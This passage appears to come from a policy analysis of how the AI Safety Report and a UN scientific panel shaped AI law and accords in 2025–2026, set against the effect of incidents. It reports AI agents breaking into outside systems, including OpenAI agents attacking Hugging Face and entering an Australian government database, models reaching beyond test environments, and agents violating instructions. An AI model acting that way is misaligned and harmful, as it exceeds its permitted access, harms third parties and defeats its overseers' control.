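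SB 53's makers credited an expert report that had used the international AI Safety Report, so the link is indirect but more than a mention. The content matches only in part. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer. This list omits the AI Safety Report's systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market.

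In February 2024, three months before the interim AI Safety Report, California legislators introduced the bill that Newsom later vetoed, so the report did not give the state the idea of regulating. The academics' work, and through it the report, more plausibly affected what the second law required. California and New York have since coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues, so the effect may extend beyond one state.

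Some of the people who worked on the AI Safety Report also worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full AI Safety Report, was one of his vice-chairs. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are to assess four risks in particular, all of which also appear in the AI Safety Report: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

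But the resemblance has an older source in the preamble to the AI Act, which already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and disinformation when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim report. Even a passage shared by the code and the AI Safety Report would be hard to interpret, because Bengio and Privitera worked on both and could have brought the same ideas to each. Their involvement in both is better evidence for the kind of influence Peter Haas described, in which experts carry their views into government themselves.

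The evidence on China is second-hand. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July discussion said that the AI Safety Report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law and are prompting work to track those risks. The participants spoke anonymously, and the summary does not identify the law. A Chinese standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The new version divides risks into three groups: those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society that follow from its use. The last group was new, and it resembles the systemic risks in the AI Safety Report, published eight months earlier. However, the framework is guidance, not law, and the committee could have added this group without drawing on the report, since the idea that a technology may harm society as a whole is common.

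### Autumn 2026

Governments did much more about advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. The order of events helps to show what they were responding to.

| Date in 2026 | New evidence | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Second full AI Safety Report | – |
| 2 June | – | US order on access to models before release |
| 1 July | UN Panel's preliminary report | – |
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents begin their attack on Hugging Face | – |
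| 21 September | UN Panel's brief on the attack | – |
| 23 September | Australia discloses that an OpenAI agent entered a government database | Security Council meets on frontier AI |
| 29 September | – | White House accord |
| 5 November | METR's findings on faster AI research at Anthropic | – |
| 29 November | Letter from the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister | – |
| 30 November | – | Britain proposes a Manchester Compact |

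The UN Panel's brief came out two days before the Security Council met. France's foreign minister chaired the session, and executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Such a meeting takes longer than two days to arrange, so the brief can hardly have caused it.

The Panel did affect what the Council heard. Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, opened his speech with the subject of the brief, the agents' behaviour over the summer. The Panel had made no recommendations, but Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). He also wanted governments to license frontier AI much as they license nuclear power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security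 Council to license frontier AI*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for some of the same things. He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A diplomat who came away supporting incident reporting could therefore have taken the idea from the Panel's co-chair or from Altman, whose company's agents had caused the incident.

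Attention to AI was rising at the UN in any case. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Both assessments were published in that period, but it also included the release of ChatGPT and the developments that followed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee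 everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

The AI Safety Report and the accord both favour several layers of protection, but the accord's layers look more like the way a bank organises its auditing than something borrowed from the report. A corporate lawyer could have suggested them without reading it.

The incidents explain the text better. One clause asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had described tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise presents the accord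 as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. Neither account mentions the AI Safety Report or the UN Panel.

The administration treated the accord as an alternative to legislation. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei called it only a start. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

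### The Manchester Compact

Two months after the accord, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that role to negotiate a Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

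Burnham relied on a national assessment. He read to the MPs from a letter by the UK's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It said that how far this would go was highly uncertain.

The letter had arrived only the day before. Liam Byrne, whose question Burnham was answering, noted that the prime minister had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year. The letter therefore gave Burnham a stronger argument for a plan he already had. Byrne also pointed out that the committee he chairs had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier. He has an interest in claiming credit, but the dates support him.

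Byrne said the previous month's urgent debate was about companies using AI to improve AI. METR had published its findings on that practice at Anthropic on 5 November, after the AI Safety Report and both of the UN Panel's publications, so the international assessments were too old to help on this question. The institute could be more current because it writes when it needs to and tests models before their release. It also employs most of the AI Safety Report's secretariat, so Burnham may have received some of the same expertise more directly. Few other governments can get it this way.

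### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which closely describes the attack on Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is relevant to the autumn's evidence about faster AI research.

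This kind of match is weak evidence, because a legislator's staff could have found the same ideas in an assessment, a company's disclosure or a newspaper. But a model's attack on an outsider explains a rule on liability for such attacks more easily than a review of the literature does.

### Supporters and objectors compared

Since early 2026, governments that supported the assessments have not consistently done more about the risks than those that did not, though they might be expected to if assessments changed policy. The United States rejected the UN Panel and withheld support from the AI Safety Report, but it took several steps at home. The order of 2 June, which came before the accord, set up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. Tanner and colleagues say it also put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the voluntary access scheme. The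 order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

The order came before both the UN Panel's first report and the attack on Hugging Face, so neither could have prompted it. Its focus on software flaws suggests that officials were reacting to the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which they could learn about directly from the company.

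Some supporters of the assessments did not become stricter on AI. The European Union told the Geneva meeting that governance needed a credible, independent scientific baseline, but the same summer it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months. Those rules mostly concern uses such as recruitment, which the AI Safety Report does not emphasise, so the delay did not contradict the report's main findings. Britain runs the report's secretariat but had no dedicated AI law when Burnham spoke.

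This comparison cannot rule out that the assessments influenced governments. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so it has more to regulate than almost any government that voted for the Panel. Both reports are also public, so American officials could read them even though their government rejected them. No country therefore serves as an example of what happens without an assessment.

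### Did the reports or the incidents matter more?

The assessments may have influenced governments by shaping how they understood incidents. Governments could have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary lapse in cybersecurity, as some of the UN Panel's critics did. The Panel interpreted it as a sign that developers may not be able to control their agents, and ten weeks later Burnham made human control the main principle of his proposal. Before the attack, both assessments had described agents that disobey instructions, so officials did not have to invent the concept in a hurry. The experts who met in July thought that discussions in different international forums were converging on the same AI risks, partly because of the two reports. A search for citations would miss most influence of this kind.

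The argument that events prompted governments to act is simpler. In February the AI Safety Report warned that tests before release were becoming less reliable, and on 1 July the UN Panel reported growing evidence that agents violated their instructions. The Security Council meeting, the accord and the British proposal all came after agents had broken into other people's systems. The Panel's brief was itself a response to the attack. Governments could also have picked up their concern about control from many others, including Altman, Amodei and the UK's own institute, who all raised the subject that autumn.

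The incidents explain the timing of government action far better than the assessments do. The warnings had already been public for months when, in July, agents did what the reports had warned about. The assessments more plausibly influenced how officials described the problem, but even that influence may be limited. The accord discusses hacking and auditing, and contains nothing as distinctive as the national targets in the 1994 sulphur protocol, which came from a computer model. Britain has yet to negotiate the Manchester Compact. If the compact's members took their definition of an AI incident from the AI Safety Report or the UN Panel, that would be much better evidence of influence than the speech that launched it.
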